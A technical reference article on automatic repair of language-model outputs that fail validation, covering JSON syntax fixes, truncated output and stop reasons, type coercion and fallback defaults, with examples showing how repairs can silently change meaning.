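# Automatic repair of failed AI outputs that changes their meaning

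## What output repair is and when it changes meaning

Output repair is the automatic correction of text that a language model has written and a checking program has rejected. Much software passes a model's answer straight to another program, such as a database that stores invoices or a payment service that issues refunds. That program may fail on a stray comma that a person would ignore. Developers therefore place a validator, a program that accepts or rejects an output by fixed criteria, between the model and whatever uses its answer. Many also add deterministic repairs, which are rules that change a rejected output so that it passes. These rules do not call a model, and they always give the same result for the same input.

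*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models that had only a written instruction to follow a format, and 28.2% of 3,997 attempts failed the check. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the 1,126 failures; without it, the rate falls to 9.3%. Some of the rejected outputs met every requirement except for their wrapping. Repair can save these usable answers, but a repair rule can also produce an output that passes the check and is wrong.

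### From the model to the program that acts on its output

*Validator OnFail Actions*, part of the documentation for Guardrails AI's library for checking model outputs, gives the example of a fast-food order. A customer writes, "I want a burger with two large fries and a coke zero." The model has to turn this into JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a plain-text format for data. In JSON, curly braces enclose an object, which is a set of named fields, and square brackets enclose a list. A value is text in quotation marks, a number, true, false, null (no value), or another object or list. The fries become `{"item": "fries", "quantity": 2}`.

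A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and permitted values an output must have. The one for the food order requires a lower-case item name and a whole-number quantity between 1 and 10. Schemas are often larger. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gives one for the question of whether two film directors share a nationality. It requires a list of directors, each with a name and a nationality, then a true-or-false answer and a written explanation. The validator rejects an output that lacks any of these fields. The schema also specifies that a nationality must be text, but not which nationality is correct.

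The validator first parses the text into data, then compares the data with the schema. Text that fails to parse never reaches the second step, so a parsing error can hide a schema violation. Verma's models often wrapped their JSON in a markdown fence (the backticks that mark a block of code), and the parser stopped there. When Verma removed the fence from 681 such outputs, only 48.0% passed. The rest had another violation, usually text over the length limit.

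The repair, if there is one, runs after the validator and before the program that acts on the record. Suppose that in the food example this program is a kitchen display. It shows whatever the record contains and never receives the customer's sentence, so nobody in the kitchen can notice that the two differ.

The same route applies when a model takes actions. A tool call is the model's request, written as structured text, to run a named function with certain arguments. The harness, the code around the model, carries it out. The model gets the list of available functions from a tool schema, which Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, describe as a declaration of callable functions with their names, descriptions, and argument structures and types. A bad repair does more harm here, because a refund to the wrong account has already gone out by the time someone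 notices, whereas a wrong row in a table of invoices can still be corrected.

### What can follow a failed check

Guardrails AI lets the developer choose, for each validator, what happens when an output fails. Its documentation demonstrates the choices by applying a toy validator, which bans two swear words, to the model reply "damn you!"

| Action | What the library does | Result for "damn you!" |
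|---|---|---|
| Log only (the default) | Records the failure and passes the text on | "damn you!" |
| Raise an exception | Stops with an error that the surrounding code must handle | An error |
| Re-ask | Prompts the model again, giving the reason for the failure | Whatever the model writes next |
| Fix | Substitutes a value that the validator computes | "you!" |
| Filter | Drops the failing field and returns the rest | An empty response |
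| Refrain | Returns nothing | An empty response |
| Fix, then re-ask | Applies the fix, validates again, and re-asks only if that fails | "you!" |

The fix deletes only the banned word, but in this sentence that word carried the content. The remaining "you!" could be a summons or an accusation, and a reader can't tell what the curse was or that there was one. Fixing and then re-asking gives the same result, although it seems more careful. The model never gets another try because the second validation looks for banned words, which the fix has just removed.

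The sample code also accidentally overwrites the reply with the censored version before it composes the error message, so the repair removes the wording that a re-ask needs to quote. If the code were run as printed, the model would receive a re-ask stating that "you!" contains toxic language, although the accompanying text shows a message with the original wording.

Raising an exception avoids all of this, but it returns no answer, and someone has to write the code that handles it. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* still recommends exceptions over fixes and re-asks for complex use cases, because the program can then respond differently to different kinds of failure.

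### A working definition of a harmless repair

Deleting a word changed the meaning of "damn you!", but deleting a comma rarely changes meaning. The difference depends on which intended outputs could have produced the broken text, where the intended output is what the system would have produced without the failure. Under the working definition coined for this reference, a repair preserves meaning when every intended output that could plausibly have produced the broken text leads to the same repaired result, as far as the later use is concerned.

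Let *b* be the broken text, *C(b)* the set of intended outputs that *b* could plausibly be a broken version of, and *r(b)* the repaired output. Let *U(x)* be what the receiving reader or program does with an output *x*. The repair preserves meaning if *U(x)* = *U(r(b))* for every *x* in *C(b)*.

A trailing comma passes this test. *json_repair*, a Python package that mends malformed JSON, opens its documentation with a user record that contains `{"name":"Ada","role":"admin",}`. JSON does not allow a comma after the last field. The model closed the object itself, so the only plausible intended output is the same object without the comma, and no later use could tell the difference. (The full example also lacks its final brace, which is a harder case: the model may have been about to write more.)

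Repair cannot reliably restore the meaning of an output that is missing a required field. If an order for fries loses its quantity, leaving `{"item": "fries"}`, the missing number could have been anything from 1 to 10. The kitchen would act differently on each, and no inserted value matches them all. The documentation of *json_repair* nevertheless lists filling in missing values, with defaults such as null or an empty string, among the package's uses. The package's author assumes that models' mistakes are simple enough to fix "without destroying the content". That is true of a missing comma but not of a missing quantity, because the content is already gone. The package has a strict mode that raises an error on ambiguous constructions, but the developer has to switch it on.

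Whether a repair changes meaning depends as much on how the output is used later as on the text itself. One of Verma's models had to give an identifier for an entity whose name was a street address, and it returned `888_7th_avenue`. This was faithful to the name, but the schema required identifiers to start with a letter. Adding "building_" to the front would satisfy the schema, but so would many other prefixes, and the task did not specify one. If the identifier is only a label inside one record, any of them will do. In Verma's pipeline, though, later steps attach facts to these identifiers, so if two steps repaired the same name differently, their identifiers would no longer refer to the same building.

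A repair that fails the test is a guess, though it may still be correct. If most people who order fries want one portion, a rule that always inserts 1 will usually be right. It still fails the test, because nothing in the broken text supports the choice. Designers will disagree about what counts as "plausible", but the definition needs the word. Without it, no repair would pass, since a sufficiently strange failure could turn any intended output into any text.

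Database theory has a similar idea. When a database breaks its own consistency rules, there are usually several minimal repairs, the smallest changes that would make it consistent again. *Complexity of Consistent Query Answering in Databases* defines a consistent answer to a query as one that holds under every minimal repair. The working definition follows the same pattern but uses plausible intended outputs instead of minimal repairs. This difference matters because the smallest change is often the wrong one. *Towards Certain Fixes with Editing Rules and Master Data* gives the example of a supplier record with the London area code 020 and the city Edinburgh. A rule can detect the conflict but can't identify which field is wrong. Changing the city to London makes the record consistent, but in this example the area code was the mistake, so the repair leaves the wrong area code in place and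 replaces the correct city with a wrong one.

Their solution is to use more information. If someone has confirmed the postcode, the program can look it up in a trusted reference table and copy the right area code. In the food order, the extra information is the customer's own sentence, which contains the word "two", but a rule given only the broken JSON cannot use it.

Some developers already roughly follow this standard. The system in *Neurosymbolic Repo-level Code Localization* (2026) has a model write small programs in the query language Datalog. If the model uses the reserved word "count" as a variable name, a rule renames the variable. The system applies such rules only when the repair is unambiguous and otherwise returns the parser's error to the model.

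### Why a pass after repair proves nothing

Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions* runs a sentence containing a name and an email address through a privacy validator under several settings. With logging only, the field `validation_passed` is False. When the developer changes the setting to fix, placeholders replace the name and address and the field is True, although the model has written nothing new.

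Developers build a repair to make outputs pass a check, so faithful and distorted repairs pass equally often. Suppose a repair rule runs on 100 outputs, keeping the meaning of 70 and changing the meaning of 30. All 100 then pass, so 70% of the passing outputs are faithful, the same share as before the check. A pass would be evidence that a repair was faithful only if faithful repairs were more likely to pass than distorted ones.

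This applies to the criterion the rule was written to meet. If a program strips a markdown fence and the contents then meet a length limit unrelated to the rule, the pass is still informative about length. Even without repair, passing a check is weak evidence that the content is true. Singh and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, since superseded, met the schema 99.3% of the time, but 79.8% of its individual values were correct. Because of that gap, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends measuring whether a tool call is right separately from whether it is well formed.

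An extreme case is the clinical schema in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (2026), whose safety flags accept only the value "true", so "false" counts as a format error. The paper's system asks the model to correct the field. A rule that simply wrote "true" would pass validation every time, whatever the patient's condition.

Researchers in automated program repair, where software searches for a change that makes a faulty program pass its tests, met this problem long ago. They call a patch plausible if it passes the tests. *ComPass* (2026) counts a patch as correct only if it is also equivalent to the fix the developer intended, and cites a 2015 finding that most plausible patches were wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) audits 39 studies and benchmarks in the field, and its central distinction is between checks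 visible during the search for a patch and evidence held back for the final assessment. Output repair is at a greater disadvantage because the developer writes the rule so that its output will pass, whereas a patch search has to find a change that passes. Evidence about a repaired output therefore has to come from something the rule was not designed to satisfy, such as the source document or a person who knows the answer. A label like "verified" is not a substitute, since *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) documents repairs that returned wrong counts under that label.

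A deterministic repair rule gives the same result each time, which makes it easy to test and reproduce, but that result can still be wrong. Fan and colleagues distinguish a unique fix, which is the same in whatever order a program applies the rules, from a certain fix, in which every field is also correct. A bad deterministic rule is in one respect worse than an erratic one, because it makes the same mistake on every matching input, so the errors add up in one direction instead of partly cancelling out.

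### Three faults behind one wrong record

Suppose the kitchen receives `{"item": "fries", "quantity": 1}` for the customer who wanted two. This could have happened in at least three ways, each needing a different fix.

The model may have written 1 in the first place. In that case the record was valid, no repair ran, and the fix is a better model or prompt. Singh and colleagues describe an error of this kind that passes schema validation, in which a model lists "American country music artist" as an occupation although the source supports only "country music artist".

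Or the model wrote the word "two" where the schema required a number, and a crude conversion rule replaced everything it could not read with 1. The repair made a correct answer wrong, so the rule has to be removed. Fan and colleagues' record, whose correct city was overwritten, is another example. In *Graph Repairs with Large Language Models* (2025), the model phi4 was supposed to repair inconsistent data with a single change. Its proposals restored consistency, but in all but two cases under one prompt format it removed the wrong link, and with it the fact that a person takes a medication. A fixed rule that deletes whatever conflicts could make the same mistake.

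The third possibility is that the model left the quantity out and the rule supplied 1. The repair then removed the error message but no correct value, because the model had given none. The dependability researcher Jean-Claude Laprie distinguishes signaled failures from unsignaled ones, and this kind of repair turns a signaled failure into an unsignaled one. The remedy is to mark the value as a guess or let the error through.

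Such concealment also does damage over time. In *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, an Internet Architecture Board document, Thomson and Schinazi (2023) conclude from experience that harm to interoperability accumulates when implementations silently accept faulty input. Internet engineers had long followed the principle that software should be liberal in what it accepts. *Springdrift* (2026), which describes a system for running AI agents, makes the same criticism of JSON repair, arguing that special-case rules pile up while the model's format drifts unnoticed. The system's developers chose strict validation with retries instead.

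Nobody can tell from the final record alone which of the three histories produced it. That takes the raw output and an independent source for the right answer. Guardrails AI keeps the raw text; its *Validation Outcome* lists it in a field beside the "validated, and potentially fixed" version, and the library logs each failure in its history. But a program that reads only the validated text and the pass flag receives a silent repair, meaning one that leaves no mark on the output.

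Without such records, people can badly misjudge the cause of a failure. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem, in which tool calls changed after the model had written them. Command shells and other software that carry a call to its destination made these changes, not repair rules. The researchers compared the call as written with what each step received. A method that used only the log of calls and results attributed 95.1% of the failures in real use to the model, although the software carrying the calls had caused more than half of them.

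## Repairing broken or cut-off text and JSON

A syntax repair changes the punctuation and structure of text that fails to parse until an ordinary parser accepts it. The repair mostly leaves the words and numbers alone, but how safe it is depends largely on whether the model had finished writing. A missing comma in a finished output usually has only one possible place, but if the output was cut off, the repair has to guess the ending.

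### The steps of a repair

*json_repair* first hands the text to Python's standard JSON parser. If that parser accepts it, the package returns the data as they are. If not, the package's own parser goes through the text and applies simple rules wherever the grammar breaks. It adds quotes, commas and closing brackets, removes comments and stray prose, and puts null or an empty string where a value is missing. (It can also use a schema to convert values.)

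The table gives invented examples of the damage such rules meet.

| Damage | Example | A possible repair | Another plausible intended output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quotes around a field name | `{item: "fries"}` | `{"item": "fries"}` | None |
| No comma between fields | `{"item": "fries" "quantity": 2}` | Add the comma | None |
| No comma between numbers | `[10 200]` | `[10, 200]` | `[10200]` |
| No quotes around text in a list | `[no salt, vinegar]` | `["no salt", "vinegar"]` | `["no salt, vinegar"]`, which may ask for neither |
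| No value | `{"item": "fries", "quantity": }` | Insert null | Any quantity from 1 to 10 |
| Two objects in one reply | `{"quantity": 1} {"quantity": 2}` | Keep the last | The first, or both |
| No closing bracket at the end | `["fries", "coke zero"` | Add the bracket | A longer list |

Missing quotes around a field name and a missing comma between two fields can go in only one place, so adding them preserves meaning. Every other repair in the table requires choosing among several possible intended outputs.

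Removing prose can also lose content. Deleting an introduction such as "Here is the order:" is harmless. But if the model adds "The customer may have meant small fries" after the closing brace, a rule that keeps only the JSON deletes the only warning in the output. Removing a comment beside a doubtful value has the same effect. If a text is too badly broken, the package returns an empty string. A program that counts the items in the result then finds none, just as it would if the customer had ordered nothing.

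The package's documentation suggests calling it in place of the standard parser. It advises against the common practice of trying the standard parser first and calling the package only if that fails, because the package then repeats the first parse. But code that runs only after a failure is a natural place to record that a repair took place. With a single call, the program by default gets the same kind of object whether or not the package changed anything. Developers can keep the two steps separate without repeating the parse by setting `skip_json_loads`, which sends the text straight to the repair parser.

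### What strict mode catches

According to its documentation, *json_repair*'s strict mode rejects these ambiguous structures: duplicate keys, missing colons, empty keys or values left by stray commas, and more than one top-level element. These are good choices. The output `{"quantity": 1, "quantity": 2}` contradicts itself, and any rule for keeping one value would be arbitrary. Two top-level objects may be a first attempt and its correction, or two separate orders.

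Even in strict mode, the package first tries Python's standard parser, which accepts a repeated key and keeps the last value. An object whose only fault is a repeated key therefore passes without an error unless the developer also sets `skip_json_loads`. The documented list also doesn't mention a missing closing bracket, so it would be unwise to rely on strict mode to detect text that stops too early.

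### When the text stops too early

Truncation, the loss of the end of an output, can be the main cause of parsing failures when outputs are long. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPLAR*, had language models read radiology reports and draw up reporting templates, which are large JSON objects that list what a radiologist should record for each organ. They examined 409 outputs from models running on their own machines. After they had removed markdown fences and reasoning text, 115 outputs still failed to parse, for the following reasons:

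| Cause | Outputs |
|---|---|
| Truncation | 78 |
| The model abandoned one attempt and started another | 17 |
| Extra closing brackets after a complete object | 17 |
| Other syntax errors, such as a trailing comma | 3 |

Only the last two causes, which account for 20 outputs, resemble the simple errors that *json_repair* was written to fix. The truncated outputs lacked up to 59 closing braces each. The parser's error messages did not reliably identify the cause. For example, when a model restarted in the middle of a piece of text, the parser reported an invalid control character. These proportions come from long outputs by local models. All outputs from the hosted models in the team's comparison parsed, but the team had excluded several other hosted models whose answers broke off.

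A short example shows why truncation is harder to repair than a missing comma. Suppose a patient's notes mention allergies to penicillin, latex and iodine, and the model's output ends like this:

`{"allergies": ["penicillin", "latex", "io`

If a list of allergies is cut off partway through "iodine", one repair rule keeps the fragment and adds the missing punctuation, which gives `{"allergies": ["penicillin", "latex", "io"]}`. Another drops the unfinished entry and gives `{"allergies": ["penicillin", "latex"]}`. Both results are valid JSON and satisfy a schema that requires a list of strings. Neither contains iodine, so a program that checks prescriptions against the list will not flag a drug that contains it.

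Keeping the fragment can make the error easier to notice. "io" looks odd enough that a nurse might ask about it, and a schema with a fixed list of allergens would reject it. Dropping it leaves a list that looks normal. But a fragment can also be a word in its own right. If the output had broken off three letters into "nutmeg", the repaired list would record an allergy to "nut". A dictionary that completed "io" to "iodine" would be right here, but it still couldn't supply any entries that the model had not yet reached.

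When strict parsing fails, Hu and colleagues use a fallback that keeps only complete structures already in the output. It cuts off an unfinished end, discards surplus closing brackets and separates repeated attempts. It never adds a field or value, and the result must still satisfy the template schema. If the fallback finds no complete template, the output remains a failure.

This rule is a sound guard against invention, because a clinician who uses the template will never see a field that the repair made up. The paper also describes the fallback as leaving the semantic content of the outputs unchanged, which is true for surplus brackets but not for truncation. If a template breaks off before it reaches the kidneys, the repaired template omits them. Unlike the allergy list, which has no other batch to draw on, the template may lose little in this system, because a later step merges templates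 from many batches of reports and another batch may supply the missing organ.

### Read the stop reason before repairing

The text alone often doesn't show whether the model had finished, but the API, the interface through which a program calls the model, usually returns that information separately. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* explains the field that holds it for Claude models. `end_turn` means the model finished, and `max_tokens` means it reached the request's limit on tokens, the words and word fragments in which models write. Other values cover a refusal, a full context window (the most text the model can handle at once) and a stop sequence, a string the developer chooses to halt generation. A stop sequence can also cut an output short if the string occurs inside a JSON value.

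Anthropic returns a cut-off answer as a successful response. It attaches a stop reason to every successful response and uses error codes only for requests that failed. Code that only catches errors will therefore pass half a list to the repair step without flagging it.

The program has to read the stop reason before it repairs the text, because the repair removes the other evidence that the output was cut off. An unclosed bracket suggests that something is missing. Once a rule has closed it, the text looks complete, and a repair function that receives only the text can't distinguish it from finished output.

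Repairing cut-off JSON is especially risky when a tool call contains numbers. The first digits of a whole number also form a whole number, so if a request for a refund of 1500 stops after two digits, closing the brackets produces a valid request for a refund of 15. When a tool call hits the token limit, Anthropic tells developers to resend the request with a higher limit. Its sample code raises the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens.

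When a program streams an answer, receiving it piece by piece, the stop reason is empty at the start and arrives only in a later event. *json_repair* has a setting that keeps partial JSON stable during streaming, which is useful for showing an unfinished answer on a screen. But a program that issues refunds from partial data acts before it can check how the answer ended.

Developers should check the stop reason even when they have set no length limit. Hu and colleagues set no limit when they tested several models from the Doubao Seed series, and four of the models still stopped for length, after between 11,541 and 21,623 tokens. A fifth model received the same prompt twice with random variation turned off. The first time, it finished normally after 10,099 tokens. The second time, it stopped for length after 10,098 tokens with five braces unclosed, so the lengths alone would not have shown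 which answer was complete.

### When more room is the right answer

If a model stopped only because it reached its token limit, the simplest remedy is to raise the limit. Venkateshmurthy (2026), in *TeXFix-Bench*, measured how often this works. Seven models received LaTeX, Typst or Markdown source that would not compile into a finished document. They had to return the whole source with the fault corrected, in at most 4,096 tokens. Of 48,651 attempts, 2,258 hit that limit.

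Venkateshmurthy reran 1,947 of these with a limit of 16,384 tokens, and 1,504 (77%) then produced a document that compiled. For Qwen3.7-max, the model with the most truncated answers, the share was 90%. So most of these failures came from the token limit, not from the models' inability to fix the document. A deterministic repair could also have made some of the cut-off documents compile by adding the missing closing commands, but their last pages would still have been missing.

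The 77% figure measures only whether the repaired documents compiled. In the main experiment, depending on the model, 13.6% to 18.5% of the repairs that compiled lost or changed a material part of the document's text, even though the instructions were to preserve everything. Models made these repairs, and a rule that only closes brackets would not rewrite a paragraph. Still, the finding means that a rerun needs its own check against the original.

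In *When Can Text Replace Vision?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model transcribe diagrams into JSON lists of boxes and links, within 1,024 tokens, and then answer questions from the transcription alone. When a transcription was invalid, they ran it again with a limit of 2,048 tokens and then, if necessary, 8,192. The higher limits solved the problem in some cases but not others, and a few format rules and one last retry dealt with what remained.

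On flowcharts generated for the study, only 111 of 406 transcriptions were valid at first. The reruns made all of them valid, and the share of correct answers rose from 27.3% to 99.5%. On 240 diagrams from a public collection, the same procedure raised valid transcriptions from 196 to 238, but correct answers only from 22.8% to 23.5%. When the model received the diagrams' true structure as text, it answered 87.1% of the questions correctly. Part of that gap arose because some questions were about link labels that the images did not show, but the model also did badly on questions about which boxes a link leads to.

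A transcription of a diagram can satisfy its schema and still omit or invent links. In one public diagram, a box named "Collaborative Planning" had links to five others. The first transcription broke off in the middle of a link. The second, made with a larger token limit, ended by itself after 1,176 tokens and satisfied the schema, but it contained only two of the five links and one that did not exist. When asked where the box's links led, the model repeated the destinations in the transcription, so its answer was wrong. An even larger limit would not have helped, because the second transcription ended before reaching its limit.

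A higher output limit may also just produce more repetition if the model is stuck in a loop. In one output from Hu and colleagues' study, the medical model MedGemma-27B filled a single field with 1,719 permitted values, of which only six were different. In the outputs that needed the fallback, 80.7% of the entries in value lists were duplicates, compared with 5.0% in outputs that parsed normally. It therefore makes sense to check for loops before a rerun.

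The team removed exact duplicates. This is harmless in a list of permitted values, but two identical lines in a food order may mean two portions, so deleting one could change the order.

### Omissions behind a normal ending

A stop reason can show that a model reached its length limit, but it can't confirm that an answer is complete, because models also end their output early without reaching the limit. In *Right Values, Wrong Places*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models 48 records and the rules for arranging them in a nested JSON object with two top-level groups of 24. A short program could do the task perfectly, so any error came from how the model wrote the output, not from difficult source material.

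Without constraints, Gemma 4 12B closed part of the structure too early in 14 of 24 outputs. The later records were still present, but at the wrong level. The researchers then used constrained decoding, which stops the model from writing any token that would break the required format. Their grammar enforced the nesting and field names, so the model could no longer put records at the wrong level. One of the 14 faulty outputs became correct, but the other 13 now lacked an entire group of 24 records.

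The missing records are worse than the misplaced ones because a program with the grouping rules can move a misplaced record back, but it can't recover a missing one from the output. In a second structure, which had the same number of levels but branched differently, 23 of 24 constrained outputs lacked a group. All of them were valid JSON and ended normally, so neither a parser nor a check of the stop reason would have detected the omissions.

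Another model, Ministral 3 8B, made no errors under the same grammar, so constrained decoding was not the only cause. Gemma's outputs also became correct once the grammar required exactly two top-level groups, a number available from the input. When a program can count the expected records in advance, comparing that count with the output takes little compute and would have caught every missing group here. This check can't be used when a model extracts allergies from free text, because nobody knows the right number in advance.

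Kato and Tarashima (2026), in *TruncProof*, build the early ending into the generation itself. Their method guarantees that JSON is complete in form before it reaches the token limit. At each step it estimates how many tokens the model would need, at the least, to close everything that is still open. Let *N* be the limit, *n* the number of tokens written so far, and *c(t)* the smallest number of further tokens needed after a candidate token *t*. The method allows *t* only if

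*n* + 1 + *c(t)* ≤ *N*.

In the allergy list, the model can write the comma after "latex" only if there is room for another entry and the closing brackets. Otherwise, it has to close the list. The output is then `{"allergies": ["penicillin", "latex"]}`, the same as after a repair that drops the fragment, although here the model never wrote a fragment.

Kato and Tarashima tested the method on 100 tasks, limiting each output to only 10% more than the length of the reference answer. The table compares it with Outlines, an earlier constrained-decoding tool that does not take the limit into account. Both used Gemma2-2B, a small, older model, and chose the most likely permitted token at each step.

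| | Outlines | TruncProof |
|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | 36 | 100 |
| Satisfies the schema | 33 | 62 |
| Exactly the reference answer | 22 | 21 |

TruncProof produced 64 more valid outputs than Outlines but one fewer correct answer. Outputs that parsed were correct 61% of the time with Outlines (22 of 36) and 21% of the time with TruncProof (21 of 100). The additional valid outputs keep the receiving program from crashing, but successful parsing is much weaker evidence that the answer is right when TruncProof is used.

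Adding a search that tries many continuations before choosing each token raised the method's number of correct answers to 58, but took about 20 times as long per token. Even then, 42 outputs were valid but wrong.

Such an output shows few signs of being incomplete. The brackets match, and the model ends within the limit, so the stop reason would normally look like that of a finished answer. A schema check would still have rejected 38 of the 100 simpler outputs. Kato and Tarashima also found that the model assigned lower probability to outputs that reached the limit than to the reference answers. The paper describes no flag for the receiving program, but one would be easy to add, because the software could record whenever lack of room blocked the token that the model would otherwise have chosen.

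### Cutting prose to a maximum length

The same loss occurs when a rule cuts ordinary text to a maximum length. Cutting is often tempting, since it is the obvious deterministic repair for over-long text, which was a frequent violation among Verma's rejected outputs.

People tend to state the main point first and qualify it afterwards, so text that is cut off can lose the qualification. "Refund every item on this order except the two gift cards" becomes "Refund every item on this order". "Penicillin allergy: ruled out by testing" becomes "Penicillin allergy", the opposite of the record's intended meaning. Cutting "Take two tablets every six hours, but no more than six a day" at the comma removes the limit and leaves instructions that add up to eight tablets a day.

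Cutting text at the end of a sentence avoids broken words but makes the loss harder to notice, because text that stops mid-word looks unfinished. If the instruction had mentioned the gift cards in a separate sentence, the shortened version would read as complete.

Text can also be cut off before it reaches a model. When Hu and colleagues' system writes a short note on what counts as normal for a template field, it cuts each medical source to 600 characters. Abstracts of medical papers usually give their conclusions last, so this cut will often remove them.

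When a program cuts a text to meet a length rule, it still has the whole text, unlike when an answer hits a token limit. It can store the original and mark the displayed version as shortened. Anthropic's sample code adds a bracketed notice to the end of answers that hit a token limit, and the same kind of notice works here if the rule reserves space for it. If another program reads the text, it needs the mark in a separate field, since it may treat the notice as part of the message.

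Often the length limit is the mistake. A developer may have chosen 200 characters because it seemed tidy, and could raise the number without harm. If the limit is real, as in a text message, the system can reject the text and ask the model for a shorter version, which may keep the exception. Cutting text at a fixed length is harmless when the reader uses the short text only to decide whether to open the full one, as with an email preview.

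## Converting values to the required type or filling in defaults

Unlike closing a bracket, coercion changes the values the model wrote. It converts a value to the type or permitted value that the schema requires, such as the text "1" to the number 1. If the output has no usable value to convert, many programs insert a preset value, called a fallback default. A conversion is riskier the more things the original text could have meant. Inserting a default is riskier than converting a value because the default does not depend on the text at all.

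### From "1" to a near match

These invented examples run roughly from safe to unsafe.

| The model wrote | The rule produces | What the conversion can lose |
|---|---|---|
| "1" for a quantity | 1 | Nothing |
| "yes" for a true-or-false field | true | Nothing, unless the field has a negative name |
| "00420" for an employee number | 420 | The difference between this employee and number 420 |
| "1,500" for a weight in kilograms | 1500 | The possible reading 1.5 |
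| "approximately 50" for a number of guests | 50 | The warning that the figure is an estimate |
| "N/A" for a test score | 0 | The fact that there is no score |
| "unapproved" for a status | "approved" | The meaning |

Converting the string "1" to the number 1 preserves meaning, because "1" could not plausibly stand for anything else. Converting "Yes" to `true` is nearly as safe, but it goes wrong when a field has a name like `no_known_allergies` and the model answers the more natural question of whether the patient has any allergies. The conversion then records that a patient with allergies has none.

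The mistake with the employee number is in the schema. An employee number is an identifier made of digits, so the correct answer is text, and a schema that requires an integer rejects it. A later program can restore the lost zeros only if all the numbers have five digits. Very long identifiers can change even without leading zeros. *llmjson*, a JSON repair package for the statistics language R, converts 64-bit integers by default to doubles, the usual computer format for decimal numbers. Its manual, *Package {llmjson}*, warns that this may lose precision. A double can represent every whole number exactly only up to 2<sup>53</sup> (9,007,199,254,740,992). An account number one higher would turn into that same number, so two customers could end up sharing a record. The package can avoid this by keeping such integers as text.

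"1,500" usually means one thousand five hundred in English and one and a half in German. The correct reading can't be determined from the text alone, but the language of the source document might indicate it, as might another number in the document, such as "12,75". A rule that always deletes commas will make German numbers with three decimal places a thousand times too large.

Converting "approximately 50" to 50 does no harm if someone only wants to know how many chairs to put out. But a rule that keeps only the first number also turns "fewer than 50" and "50 to 80" into 50. Replacing "N/A" with 0 is worse, because it turns missing information into a measurement. If three students have the scores 80, 90 and "N/A", the average of the known scores is 85. Replacing "N/A" with 0 lowers the average to 56.7.

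Near matches are hard to judge because they range from typing errors to opposites. Changing "aproved" to "approved" is safe. But "unapproved" is only two letters away from "approved", so a rule that picks the permitted value that needs the fewest letter changes will reverse the decision.

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a similar error. A language model graded answers to trivia questions as CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR, and a parser first checked whether the verdict contained the word "CORRECT". "INCORRECT" also contains it, so the parser counted every INCORRECT verdict as CORRECT. The first run reported 190 correct answers, 10 retractions and no incorrect answers, which gave a small model an initial accuracy of 100%. The researchers had read some of the model's wrong answers, so they knew the result was impossible and found the bug.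 If the parser had misread only a tenth of the wrong answers, the result would have looked believable.

### Gene names that became dates

The best-measured case of harmful coercion comes from spreadsheets. When a biologist enters the gene symbol SEPT2 in Microsoft Excel, the program by default converts it to a date and shows 2-Sep. MARCH1 and MARC1 are different genes, but both become 1-Mar, so the cell no longer shows which one was entered. Zeeberg and colleagues described the problem in *Mistaken Identifiers* in 2004.

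Twelve years later, Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, scanned the Excel gene lists published with papers in 18 journals and found errors in 704 of 3,597 papers (19.6%). Abeysooriya and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, found that the publicity had not helped, with errors in 3,436 of 11,117 papers from 2014 to 2020 (30.9%). The rate was higher partly because their software also detected gene names that Excel had turned into five-digit numbers, its internal format for dates. Both percentages count papers with at least one error, so the share of individual gene names affected is much smaller.

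In 2020 the committee that approves human gene names published guidelines under which SEPT1 became SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 became MARCHF1, so that Excel would no longer convert them to dates. Microsoft added a setting to turn off the conversion in 2023.

Excel's date-conversion rule changed valid text without marking the change. The rule probably suits most people who type something that looks like a date, so its error rate across all users may be tiny. The errors fell on people entering gene symbols that look like dates, a group that a developer can easily miss when testing on typical inputs. Taking the type from a schema instead of from the text's appearance would have prevented this error, because the schema would define gene symbols as text.

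### Schema-guided repair in json_repair

*json_repair* can use a schema to guide its repairs, a feature still in beta. In the standard mode, it fills in missing values, removes fields that the schema does not allow, and makes simple value conversions that its documentation describes as safe. For example, "1" becomes 1 in an integer field, and "yes", "no", 1 and 0 become true or false in a Boolean field.

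The optional salvage mode can also drop list items it can't repair, unwrap an object from a one-item list, or turn a list into an object by matching the values to the schema's fields in order. It can fill a missing required field with the schema's default, the only permitted value, the first of several permitted values, or an empty list or object. If the result still doesn't satisfy the schema, the package raises an error.

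When given a schema, the package converts values even in valid JSON such as `{"quantity": "1"}`, which it would otherwise return unchanged. Developers therefore can't assume that output that parsed successfully still matches what the model wrote. They also can't combine a schema with strict mode. Even without a schema, the setting `skip_json_loads` can change the structure or values of valid JSON, according to the documentation, so developers who use it to catch repeated keys risk altering valid output.

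Matching a list to fields by order works well when the fields have different types. If the model writes `["fries", 2]` and the schema has an item and a quantity, the values fit only one way. But if a travel booking has an origin and a destination, and the model writes `["Lisbon", "Oslo"]`, either city could go in either field. The package's documentation limits the rule to cases where the shape is unambiguous, but this list meets that condition. If the model put the destination first, the booking would send the traveller in the wrong direction.

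Filling in the first permitted value is the most dangerous of these repairs. Suppose an insurer's schema requires a status for each claim and lists the permitted values as approved, pending and rejected. The model omits the status and returns `{"claim_id": "C-118"}`. In salvage mode, the repaired record can be `{"claim_id": "C-118", "status": "approved"}`, and a program that pays approved claims will pay this one.

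The documentation describes such fills as cases where "a safe value can be inferred". That is true when the schema permits only one value. Here it permits three, and the repair uses whichever one the developer listed first. The list happens to be in alphabetical order. If a colleague later moved "rejected" to the front, every valid record would still pass validation, because order doesn't affect it, but all claims with a missing status would be rejected instead of succeeding.

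If 20 claims in 1,000 lack a status and the insurer normally approves 60% of claims, the rule will wrongly approve about 8 of the 20. The real number is probably higher, because a model may leave out the status precisely when the file does not settle the claim. Putting "pending" first would do less damage, since somebody would probably look at the claim, but it would still hide the failure. It is better to return an error or use a separate value, such as "unknown", that the payment program never acts on.

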